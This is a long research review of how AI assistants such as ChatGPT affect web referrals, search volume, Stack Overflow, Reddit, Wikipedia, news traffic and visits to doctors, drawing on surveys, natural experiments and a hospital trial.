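A referral is a visit to a website that starts from a link in a search engine or an assistant. Shi and colleagues matched referrals to the ChatGPT sessions and Google queries they came from, and found at least one in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referrals from it, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google. The share of Google queries without a recorded referral, 68.9%, is close to a figure from early 2026 that UCLA Anderson Review cites, in which up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to an outside site.

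The gap remained when Shi and colleagues compared the same household's use of ChatGPT and Google in the same week, and when they controlled for the kind of site the household was browsing at the time. The share of ChatGPT sessions with a referral rose from about 2.6% to nearly 6.7% as more people gained access to its search feature, but stayed far below Google's, so ChatGPT's inability to search in the early months does not fully explain the gap.

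A ChatGPT session can contain a dozen questions, though, so the rate per question must be lower still. The gap is smaller when measured by total visits. Shi and colleagues recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT over 409,133 sessions, or 0.41 per session, against 0.51 per Google query. If both the 0.41 and the 5.4% are right, the few sessions with a referral must have averaged seven or eight visits each. Someone checking sources for an essay might make that many, but the method may also have failed to connect some visits with their sessions, in which case 5.4% is too low.

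Gholami and colleagues instead conclude that people go on to outside websites at similar rates after using an assistant and after using a search engine. They measured the traffic that followed a query, while Shi and colleagues counted only visits whose technical record named the assistant as the source. If someone reads in ChatGPT that a museum is free on Sundays and then types in the museum's web address, only Gholami and colleagues would count the visit.

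ChatGPT also sends people to different sites than Google does. A larger share of its referrals went to reference sites (by 13.1 percentage points), online tools (8.8) and academic research (5.4), and a smaller share went to social media (by 15.7 points) and sites that depend on advertising (27.5). Reference sites can therefore get a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's and still lose visits overall, if people no longer make the searches that used to bring them there.

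### How much searching happens in ChatGPT

In November 2026 OpenAI stated that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many searches as Google. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer products, referred to "search-like queries" (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web and leaves out requests such as defining a term (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). It did not give a source for Google's volume, and Ehsan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that the comparison therefore lacks a baseline.

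ChatGPT's share of search depends almost entirely on which prompts count as searches. Google reported in early 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, according to PPC Land. The same article puts ChatGPT at about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search* gives a much lower estimate of ChatGPT's volume by Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro, who counted only prompts that resemble searches.

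| What counts as a ChatGPT search | ChatGPT a day | Google a day | ChatGPT as a share of Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, July 2025 | 2.5 billion | 13.7 billion | 18% |
| The 24% of prompts that seek information, July 2025 | 0.6 billion | 13.7 billion | 4% |
| Fishkin's "search-like" prompts, 2025 | 66 million | 14 billion | 0.5% |
| Questions that send ChatGPT to the web, November 2026 | Not published | Not published | 20% |

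If OpenAI's claim refers to Google's published total of 13.7 billion searches a day, a fifth would be 2.7 billion, more than all of ChatGPT's daily prompts in July 2025. ChatGPT has since grown from 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion. If each user still sent as many messages, there would be about 4.3 billion a day, and nearly two thirds would have to trigger a web search to reach 2.7 billion. That seems high, since only about a quarter of prompts sought information in July 2025, and MediaPost reports Semrush data showing that the share of ChatGPT sessions using web search fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. But ChatGPT may also search the web when people ask for advice or shopping help, people may now send more messages each, and OpenAI may have used a lower figure for Google.

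ChatGPT would be a considerable search service even with a much smaller share. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the market after more than a decade of effort, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026). The same report, citing The Verge, adds that ChatGPT's search probably relies heavily on Bing, along with OpenAI's own index. If so, some people who have switched from a search engine to an assistant are still using a search engine indirectly.

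On 31 August 2026, the European Union designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported that about 159.1 million people a month used ChatGPT's search feature in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

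These totals don't show how many searches ChatGPT has taken from Google, because people ask it many questions they would never have typed into a search engine. The adoption studies allow a rough guess. If all 1.2 billion weekly users made 7.1 to 13.8 fewer searches a week, search engines would have lost 1.2 to 2.4 billion searches a day, or roughly 9% to 17% of Google's published total. This is probably too high, because it assumes that every user has had ChatGPT for at least five months and previously searched as much as an American household with a computer. Google's total from early 2025 is too old to show whether its searches have fallen by nearly that much.

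## Question forums, Wikipedia and news sites

Search engines mostly send people to pages that others have written. Assistants can reduce visits to those pages directly, when people ask an assistant instead of opening the site, or indirectly, when people stop making the searches that used to lead there. Under premise 3, sites that mainly explain things should lose far more visitors than sites people visit to hear from other people. Stack Overflow, where programmers solve technical problems, and Reddit, which hosts communities on almost any subject, can be compared because on each site users write the questions and the answers.

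### Stack Overflow

Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow, which launched in 2008. Other programmers answer, and readers vote on the posts. The posts stay online, so one answer can help thousands of later visitors.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives the best-known early estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. It counts questions and answers together from January 2022 to May 2023 and compares Stack Overflow with four similar forums where ChatGPT was a weaker alternative. Two were programming forums for Russia and China, where ChatGPT is not officially available, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at at the time. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than the comparison implied. The average reduction over the six months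 was 15%, because the gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT.

Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year. At the 2016 to 2022 rate of roughly 7,000 a year, that drop would have taken nearly three years. It was larger for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had more training material. This fits premise 3, since posting fell most where the assistant was probably best.

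Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, counted only questions and estimated an average fall of 14%, with a drop of 28% by May 2023. The two teams agree on the size of the effect but not on which posts disappeared. Xue and colleagues found that people stopped asking simpler and lower-quality questions first, and that inexperienced users changed their behaviour most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among novices and experts, and little change in the votes that posts received. The findings may differ partly because votes are a crude measure of quality. Later work is closer to Xue and colleagues' findings. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* (2026) concludes that people increasingly bring harder problems to the site. According to a Rotterdam School of Management summary of research by Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn, switching to ChatGPT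 depends on how complex the question is and how the person used forums before.

Both estimates end in May 2023, and the number of questions posted on the site has fallen much further since. The figures below are from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German trade article that takes them from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (highest month) | 207,169 |
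| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly counts change a little each time someone runs the query. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 for December 2025. The database also leaves out deleted questions, which probably makes the older months look smaller than they were. The current count can't be stated more exactly than "about 1,000 a month", a fall of about 99% since ChatGPT's release.

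The site was shrinking before that. Monthly questions fell by almost half between 2014 and late 2022. The decline was faster towards the end, with PPC Land's yearly totals falling from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 15% a year. If that rate had continued, the site would still have received about 58,000 questions in September 2026, about sixty times the actual number.

Some of the remaining fall has other causes. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and to changes in the site's rules on AI-written content. Many programmers also disliked how quickly moderators closed questions. PPC Land mentions a study in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative scores. But programmers were still posting more than a million questions a year under this kind of moderation. Harsh moderation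 probably helps explain why they left so fast once they had an alternative, but not why they began to leave in such numbers in 2023.

Stack Overflow disputes that its site is dying. In a statement that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reprints, the company's head of community cites a survey in which 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions. Some also said they asked more advanced questions and used the site to check AI answers. The survey had more than 30,000 respondents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

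Both uses would make Stack Overflow partly a complement to assistants, but the question counts limit how common the first can be. Stack Overflow received only 969 questions in September 2026, less than 1% of the number in November 2022. Even if all 969 were hard, people were asking fewer hard questions there than in November 2022, unless fewer than 1% of questions were hard then. The average question may have become harder only because the number of easy questions fell faster.

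These figures count posts, but people probably spend most of their time on such a site reading. PPC Land points out that a site can lose nearly all its new questions and still have many visitors to its archive. The collapse in questions is therefore strong evidence that programmers stopped asking each other for help in this forum, but weaker evidence of how much less time people spend on the site.

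### Advice communities on Reddit

Reddit's record is different. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki sorted Reddit communities into types before looking at any results. One group is 26 communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer repair. An assistant can directly answer many of the questions posted there. The comparison group is 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos.

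They compared posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from the same months a year later. Posts in advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities, with a 95% range from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. That range excludes the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn estimated for 17 Reddit advice communities, as well as both estimates for Stack Overflow.

### Placebo dates

To check that the two groups would have changed alike without ChatGPT, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the whole calculation for 66 "placebo" dates, treating each as if it were ChatGPT's launch date. These dates all came before ChatGPT existed, so any result other than zero comes from chance or from the groups already growing at different rates.

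They ran the same tests on two more types of community. One offers emotional support, for instance to people who are grieving or giving up drink. The other answers questions asked out of curiosity, such as requests to identify a strange object or explain something in simple terms. The table converts their estimates to percentage changes in posts relative to hobby communities.

| Type of community | Change at ChatGPT's release | Average at 66 placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
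|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (26) | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Emotional support (29) | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity (6) | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

An assistant is a good substitute for curiosity communities. Their posts fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.002). This is not strong support for premise 3, because the placebo dates show that the same communities had been losing about 18% a year against hobby communities for at least five years.

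Suppose a curiosity community and a hobby community each received 1,000 posts a month in 2017, and the hobby community never changed. If the curiosity community's posts fell 18% a year, it would receive 820 a month in 2018, about 370 in 2022 and about 300 in 2023. A researcher who compares any year with the next will find an 18% fall, including the years on either side of ChatGPT's release. The p-value shows that the fall was real, but not what caused it.

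Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that search engines, instant answers or the ageing of Reddit itself may already have been reducing the number of these questions. ChatGPT could still have had some effect, because the group had only six communities and their method would have missed a change in the trend of less than about 9%.

Drift could also explain some of the declines in other published studies. Gao and Hahn compared advice communities with the same communities a year earlier, so their estimate includes any long-running trend. At the placebo dates, when nothing had happened, advice communities sometimes appeared to lose 12.5% or gain 9.7% in a year, so a fall of 8.3% is within the normal range. Comparing different types of community is even riskier. Curiosity communities fell behind support communities by about 26% a year on average, which a study comparing the two could have reported as an effect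 of AI.

The same reasoning weakens Ibrahim and Zaki's own result a little. They can rule out small falls partly because their estimate happened to be positive. With an estimate of zero, the same margin of error would have allowed a fall of about 8%. If the placebo results are a fair guide to how far advice communities drift in an ordinary year, the margin should be wider, and the data would rule out only falls of more than about 7%, even with the positive estimate. That figure is rough because the 66 placebo periods overlap. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated beforehand that the design would reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more. So the study is good evidence against a fall of 25%, as on Stack Overflow, but weak evidence against one of a few percent.

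### Later years and AI-written posts

The main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used assistants than now. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, and found that posts in advice communities rose by 24% relative to hobby communities. They don't attribute this rise to ChatGPT. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and launched AI Overviews that May, and either could have changed how many people reached Reddit.

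Some of the later posts may also come from AI, and enough of them could keep the total steady while fewer people asked for help. Ibrahim and Zaki used software to estimate how machine-like 274,411 posts were. The share of AI-written posts seems to have risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. That difference would have to be about 5 points for the 2023 data to be consistent with an 8.3% fall. For three of the four AI models they used to calibrate the software, the margin of error extends past 5 points, so this check is reassuring but not conclusive.

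The answers are harder to check because the software had trouble recognising AI-written comments and detected almost none from two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Someone who asks for advice on Reddit may get a reply that another user copied from an assistant, and the counts would not show it.

Post counts also leave out people who only read. Someone with a question about a tenancy may once have read ten old threads on a Reddit legal forum and may now ask an assistant instead. That would reduce the time spent on Reddit but not the number of posts.

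### Why the two forums differ

Subject matter alone does not explain the difference, because programmers behaved differently depending on the forum. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research by Burtch, Lee and Chen, which found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but found no comparable decline in Reddit communities for software developers. Burtch and colleagues attributed this to Reddit's stronger social ties. They compared each community with itself a year earlier, so the same objection about drift applies.

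Stack Overflow also has strict rules about what people may ask. Someone with a borderline question risked having it closed, whereas ChatGPT would answer it. On Reddit the same person could ask casually and get sympathy, jokes or a story from somebody with the same problem. Ibrahim and Zaki add that an assistant can help people write a better question before they post it, which would make it a complement to the forum.

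This is roughly what premise 3 predicts if the need is defined carefully. Stack Overflow offered little besides a correct answer, so an assistant could replace nearly everything people went there for. But as with television and comics, this definition was made after the result was known. In 2022 most people would probably have said that legal advice on Reddit and programming advice on Stack Overflow met the same kind of need.

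### Google's summaries and Reddit comments

AI summaries can send people to a forum or keep them away. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Reddit. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but does not let AI Overviews cite them. If summaries affect Reddit, activity in general communities should change relative to adult ones once the summaries spread.

The study covered 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and used 15 August 2024 as the starting date, when Google extended the summaries from the United States to six more countries. Comments in general communities rose by 12.6 a day relative to adult communities, or 12.0% of their earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the growth came mainly from more people joining in. The number of new posts did not change detectably. One possible reason is that people who followed a link from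 a summary joined an existing discussion.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%. Both results can be true, because Reddit may get a larger share of fewer clicks. Small and medium-sized communities gained most in percentage terms, and Zhang and colleagues think the summaries led people to communities they would not otherwise have found.

The 12% estimate is less secure than the size of the dataset suggests. General communities gained 9.2 comments a day and adult communities lost 3.4, so over a quarter of the estimated effect is a decline in the comparison group. Comments in general communities were already rising relative to adult ones in the months before August. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the American launch of AI Overviews in May, but another cause that favoured general communities would produce the same pattern. Their sensitivity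 test shows that the result for comments would lose statistical significance if the two groups had later drifted apart by more than about 30% of the largest difference in drift before August.

The effect depended on the type of community. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to separate communities where people get most of the value from reading posts from those where the discussion itself matters. Discussion communities gained 17.6 comments a day and the others 7.7. They estimate that after Google launched its conversational AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the gain fell to about 4.6 comments a day in discussion communities and about 4.8 in the others. Short summaries seem to have drawn people to Reddit's discussions, while conversations with the search engine seem to have given them less reason to visit. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3 on Reddit, because the forum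 stayed the same while Google's AI search became a closer substitute. The data after AI Mode cover only about four months.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia gives facts and explanations, so premise 3 implies large losses. However, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, found no fall in page views, visitors, edits or editors across twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. Views and visitors rose after ChatGPT's release, but less in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT than in languages such as Russian and Farsi, whose speakers mostly could not. ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth, but the war in Ukraine also gave people in Russia, one of the countries without ChatGPT, new reasons to look things up.

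More recent figures do show a loss. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because crawlers (automated programs) were collecting its pages. Total visits alone would therefore suggest that Wikipedia was growing.

Assistants may have caused little of this fall. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimating that Google's AI summaries reduced Wikipedia's page views by about 15%. This can exceed the 8% decline because it is relative to what views would otherwise have been, while the 8% is the change from one year to the next. The two figures may also cover different pages and months. Together they make a large separate effect of assistants unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

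People had reason to skip Wikipedia even before AI summaries, because Google already showed facts from it in boxes on the results page. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention earlier work that calls this the "paradox of re-use," in which people need to visit Wikipedia less as its material becomes more useful to other services. Assistants and AI summaries extend this, and someone who stops opening Wikipedia may still be reading its content there.

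### News sites

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found no sudden fall in visits to 30 American newspaper sites after ChatGPT's release. They used software to look for lasting shifts in traffic, and the clearest came in August 2024. Relative to visits to the 100 largest retail sites, visits to the newspaper sites were 13.2% lower in the six months after that shift than in the six months before.

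There are two reasons to doubt that assistants caused all of this. The researchers chose August 2024 because the data showed a fall around then, which makes a large estimate more likely whatever the cause. The later six months also include the Christmas shopping season, when retail sites are busiest, so newspapers may look worse by comparison.

AI summaries on search pages also don't easily explain the fall in traffic, because most of the loss was in direct visits, where people open the newspaper's site themselves, rather than in visits from Google. Assistants could replace direct visits if people asked them for the news instead, but only 6% to 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's surveys used chatbots for news each week. Changes in readers' habits unrelated to AI remain a plausible cause.

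Figures from the advertising industry suggest falls of a similar size. PPC Land reports that Teads, an advertising company, told investors that page views across its network of publishers fell by 10% to 15% in the third quarter of 2025. Index Exchange, another advertising company, found that opportunities to show advertisements fell at 69% of its publishers during 2025, with the sharpest declines in health and education. News sites had smaller declines. Premise 3 predicts this order, because an assistant can explain a symptom or a school subject from its training data, but someone has to report today's news.

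None of these figures separates the effect of assistants from that of AI summaries. Researchers can study summaries by hiding them from some people, as Agarwal and Sen did, or by comparing pages that Google may summarise with pages it may not. No similar rule keeps assistants away from one set of news sites. Publishers can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay out, and about 80% of the top publishers in Zhao and Berman's data did so in 2023, but assistants can still answer readers' questions from other sources. Blocking may even have reduced publishers' traffic, as total visits fell by about 10% in the 12 weeks after a publisher blocked the crawlers. Some of the lost visits may have been the crawlers' own, though, and the estimate for human visitors is too noisy to show whether their visits fell.

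### When users produce the source

The displacement hypothesis comes from research on media that professionals produce. A television programme doesn't get worse when half its viewers switch off, unless the broadcaster runs out of money. But a forum's content comes from its users. When a programmer asks an assistant instead of Stack Overflow, the forum loses both the time the programmer would have spent there and a question that others would have answered and thousands might have read.

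This loss does not appear in anyone's time budget. Suppose a programmer used to spend 20 minutes writing a question, two people spent 10 minutes each answering it, and 500 people later found the answer. If the programmer asks an assistant instead, a time diary will show that one person saved most of 20 minutes, but not that 500 others, some of whom don't use assistants, lost a page that would have solved their problem. The effect on others can be larger than the effect on the person who switched.

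A fall in the number of questions can also cause a further fall, because the people who answer them have less to do and leave. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study by Kenny Ching, which followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Xue and colleagues also found that the site kept fewer of its users and attracted fewer new ones.

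This second channel seems to matter on Stack Overflow. The site's surveys put the share of developers who use AI tools at 44% in 2023 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). If every developer who used AI tools had stopped asking questions and everyone else had carried on as before, the share still asking would have fallen from 56% to 21%, a drop of about 62%. Adding the earlier decline of 15% a year brings the drop to about 73%. Yearly questions actually fell by 86%, from 788,512 to 108,981. Some developers who did not use AI tools must also have stopped asking, unless those who adopted AI between the two surveys had been unusually heavy posters. The shares are approximate because respondents chose to take part.

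People who never use an assistant can therefore lose a source because others do. Stack Overflow's archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still there, but it is going out of date. KIberblick points out that a public answer came with a date and with comments warning when it no longer worked, whereas an assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history. The archive was probably always ageing, but it now gets almost no new questions. At 1,000 a month, it adds 12,000 a year, or 0.05% of the questions it already holds. If a tenth of its questions went out of date each year, it would need about 2.4 million new ones to replace them, which is more than it received in its best year.

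The loss also affects the assistants, because AI companies trained their models on Stack Overflow's posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that models will have less new human writing to learn from, and they compare training a model on another model's text to photocopying a photocopy. They add that conversations with an assistant belong to the company that runs it, so knowledge that used to be public becomes private and the companies with the most users gain an advantage.

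Assistants have nonetheless become much better at programming since the number of new questions on Stack Overflow began to fall. They can learn from documentation, published code and running programs to test them, so they may depend less on the forum than the warning implies. The risk is greater for knowledge that nobody writes down elsewhere, such as an undocumented bug in a new software release. Stack Overflow is also testing a service where AI agents can share solutions with each other, which could provide some of this knowledge.

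## Advice from doctors, lawyers and other professionals

Most people see a doctor only a few times a year and a lawyer less often still, whereas a programmer could spend hours a month on Stack Overflow. *Web and/or MD?* (Ryan-Claytor, 2025) pooled American health surveys from 2012 to 2018. Excluding emergencies, 17% of adults had not seen a doctor or other health professional in the past year, and another 44% had made one to three visits. The survey answers imply an average of about 3.6 visits a year. At half an hour each, these visits take less than two hours a year. An active user of assistants spends that much time with them in four days, at the forecast rate of 32 minutes a day. Doctor visits take so little time that people don't have to give them up to use ChatGPT.

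Price, waiting and access limit these visits more than spare time does. EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* lists the reasons that recent users gave for asking AI about their health, based on a survey of 5,660 American adults by Gallup and West Health in late 2025. Of these users, 27% did not want to pay for a visit, 14% could not pay for one, 16% could not get an appointment and 21% had no time for one. An assistant principal in a PBS report, who sometimes works 70 hours a week, said she did not necessarily have time to see a doctor about something minor. But she lacks free time when the doctor's office is open, and using an assistant in the evening does not reduce that time.

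Premises 1 and 2 therefore matter little for professionals. If assistants displace professionals, it will be because assistants are cheaper, are easier to reach and do enough of the same job.

### The parts of a professional's service

How much of the job an assistant can do depends on which part of the service a client needs.

| Part | Example | What an assistant can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What a blood test measures | Most of it, at any hour and often free |
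| Judgement on the particular case | Whether this person's chest pain needs treatment | Some, from what the person types or uploads |
| Legal authority | Prescribing a drug, certifying a document, filing a case for a client | None |
| Accountability | A patient can complain to a regulator or sue | Very little |
| Human support | Company and reassurance after bad news | Conversation, but not a person |

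The main thing assistants add to what websites already offered is that they can judge a particular case, taking account of one person's age, symptoms and test results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied patients who could use a chatbot before a hospital appointment. Two thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a cause. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 41% of Americans who had used AI for health said they had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results.

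The companies deliberately limit this judgement. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's models should, under its guidelines, give medical information but not definitive advice, and refer people to licensed professionals. One stated aim of the guidelines is to protect the company from legal harm. AI companies have reason to avoid the responsibility that a doctor takes for a diagnosis, and an assistant that follows such rules will send some users to a doctor.

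The law protects doctors from displacement better than it protects lawyers. Patients need a prescription for many drugs, but Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal civil cases since 1789. If an assistant can draft the complaint that starts a lawsuit, a person can file it without a lawyer.

### Four outcomes of asking an assistant

When someone asks an assistant a question that a professional could have answered, there are four possible outcomes:

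- The assistant replaces a visit. The person would have gone, stays away and did not need to go.
- The assistant replaces having no advice. The person would not have seen a professional in any case.
- The assistant prompts or prepares for a visit. The person goes because of the answer, or goes anyway with better questions.
- The assistant delays a visit that was needed. The person stays away and has to go later, perhaps in a worse state.

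Someone who asks an AI assistant about a rash and does not see a doctor could fit any of these cases except the prompted or prepared visit. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the person would otherwise have done and whether the rash was serious.

The example below uses invented numbers. Residents of each of two towns ask an assistant a total of 100 health questions. The table separates the doctor visits that the assistant prompts from those that would have happened anyway.

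| Outcome | Visits in the first month, per question | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a visit | −1 | 12 | 4 |
| Replaces having no advice | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Prepares for or follows up a visit | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Prompts a visit | +1 | 8 | 18 |
| Delays a needed visit | −1, made up later | 5 | 3 |
| Net change in visits, first month | | −9 | +11 |
| Net change in visits, whole year | | −4 | +14 |

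People ask the assistant equally often in both towns, but doctors lose patients in Town A and gain them in Town B. The share of people who ask AI about their health therefore does not measure how many visits doctors lose. Asking people whether they went on to see a doctor is not enough either. In Town A, 62 of the 100 questions did not lead to a visit that month, but only 17 of those 62 would have led to a visit without the assistant.

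### The web as a precedent

Doctors faced the same question when health information moved online. By 2008, 61% of American adults had looked up health topics on the internet, and Pew Research Center concluded that they still turned to professionals. General Social Survey data likewise showed no decline in the use of older sources of health information.

Researchers who interviewed the same American adults in 2005 and 2006 found that using the internet for health information led to more visits to doctors. Ryan-Claytor later found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of about 500,000 adults. People who had looked up health information online had 67% higher odds of having seen a health professional that year. For example, if 80% of people who hadn't looked online had seen one, about 87% of those who had looked would have done so. The difference was largest among younger adults and people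 with a bachelor's degree.

The more-more pattern could explain much of this, because a worrying symptom leads people both to search online and to see a doctor. Ryan-Claytor controlled for insurance, chronic illness and self-rated health, but these controls would miss a new symptom, such as a lump found last month. She reports an association and does not try to show that searching caused the visits. Other research has found less use of health services among internet users, and Yigzaw, Wynn and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Association Between Health Information Seeking on the Internet and Physician Visits* that the field had no consensus.

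Surveys that asked people directly suggest small effects in both directions. In seven European countries, only 6% said they had made, cancelled or changed a doctor's appointment because of what they did online, according to *European citizens' use of E-health services*. About a quarter used the internet to prepare for or follow up an appointment, and a third of internet users had taken suggestions or questions about a diagnosis to their doctor.

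Figures on follow-up visits from the web era can also overstate the loss to doctors. Ryan-Claytor cites a 2013 Pew survey in which more than a third of Americans who had diagnosed themselves online said they had not gone to a clinician about it. But in her data from the same years, people who searched for health information were more likely to see a doctor than those who did not. Many of the people in the survey who stayed away would probably not have gone anyway.

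The web is strongest as a precedent for how people get information. Websites offered little judgement on individual cases, so assistants that offer it could still replace visits to professionals that the web did not.

### What people do after asking about their health

In three American surveys, between a quarter and a third of adults said they use AI for health. KFF found that 32% had done so in the past year, compared with 80% who had sought health information or advice from a professional. Of those who had used AI for physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Those who did not follow up make up about 12% of all adults and 21% of adults under 30.

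Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. A quarter used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. Most people in the last two groups had presumably already seen a professional. Fifteen percent used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, which could lead to any of the four outcomes.

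West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* has the best survey question, because it asks about providers whom people "otherwise would have seen" if not for AI's advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit for this reason in the past 30 days. Far more had used AI for their own research before a visit (59%) or after one (56%).

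Raynes and Maese project the 14% to about 14 million adults, which would require 100 million recent users. But West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which uses the same survey, reports that only about 66 million have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is 9 million. The 100 million may include people who only read AI summaries in search results, since 55% of recent users named those as a source.

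American adults average 3.6 visits a year, which adds up to roughly 80 million visits a month. If 9 to 14 million people each skipped one visit in a month, the total would fall by between a ninth and a sixth. A drop that large ought to be obvious in the records of clinics and insurers, but there does not seem to be a published study that has looked for it there.

The true net loss is probably smaller, because people may count visits they were only considering and the 14% leaves out visits people made because of AI. About 22% of recent users said it had helped them identify health problems earlier, which may have led them to see a doctor sooner. The survey therefore shows that assistants replace or delay some visits, but not whether doctors see fewer patients overall.

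### A trial with real appointments

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on actual visits, from an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. The experiment covered 12,498 appointments that patients booked online with 117 doctors. For a randomly chosen half, the hospital gave patients a link to a medical chatbot built on a general language model when they booked. Patients booked about a day ahead on average, and used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access.

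Access to the chatbot did not change whether patients turned up, but the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the whole difference came from the patients who used the chatbot, their prescription rate fell by 27 points and their testing rate rose by 16 points, about six times the overall changes.

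The chatbot's cautions may explain this. In the conversation logs, it attached a caution to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found the same imbalance. They attribute it to developers' fear of liability, since a company risks more by recommending a drug than by recommending a test. The chatbot reduced demand for the hospital's drugs and increased demand for its tests, but total spending on the two did not change measurably.

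Patients with access were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to come back within two weeks, or about 70 fewer return visits among the 5,828 patients in the group. The assistant may have replaced a few visits, but the estimate is only marginally significant, and it loses significance when Chen and colleagues count only each patient's first visit or allow for similarities among patients of the same doctor.

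The trial is good evidence that using an assistant rarely leads people to cancel a visit the day before, and that preparation can change the visit itself. It does not show whether assistants stop people from booking in the first place, because everyone in it had already booked. Someone who asks an assistant about a cough and never makes an appointment would not appear in the data.

The experiment included 117 doctors who had some patients with access to the chatbot and 62 doctors whose patients never had it. Patients without access received much the same treatment from either group. The chatbot's effects were therefore limited to the people who used it, whereas a forum gets worse for everyone when some of its users switch to an assistant.

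### Mental health and young people

Professional help for mental health is often hard to get, and people follow up less. KFF found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and that 42% of them later saw a mental health professional. Use was higher among adults under 30 (28%) and uninsured people (30%, compared with 14% of insured people). The insurance gap suggests that many users would otherwise have gone without advice, though uninsured people also tend to be younger.

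Mental health is also where an assistant comes closest to offering support as well as information. Some 9% of American adults told KFF they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion. In the June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. For stress, the figures were 29% and 22%. Pew asked all adults, so the answers reflect opinion more than experience.

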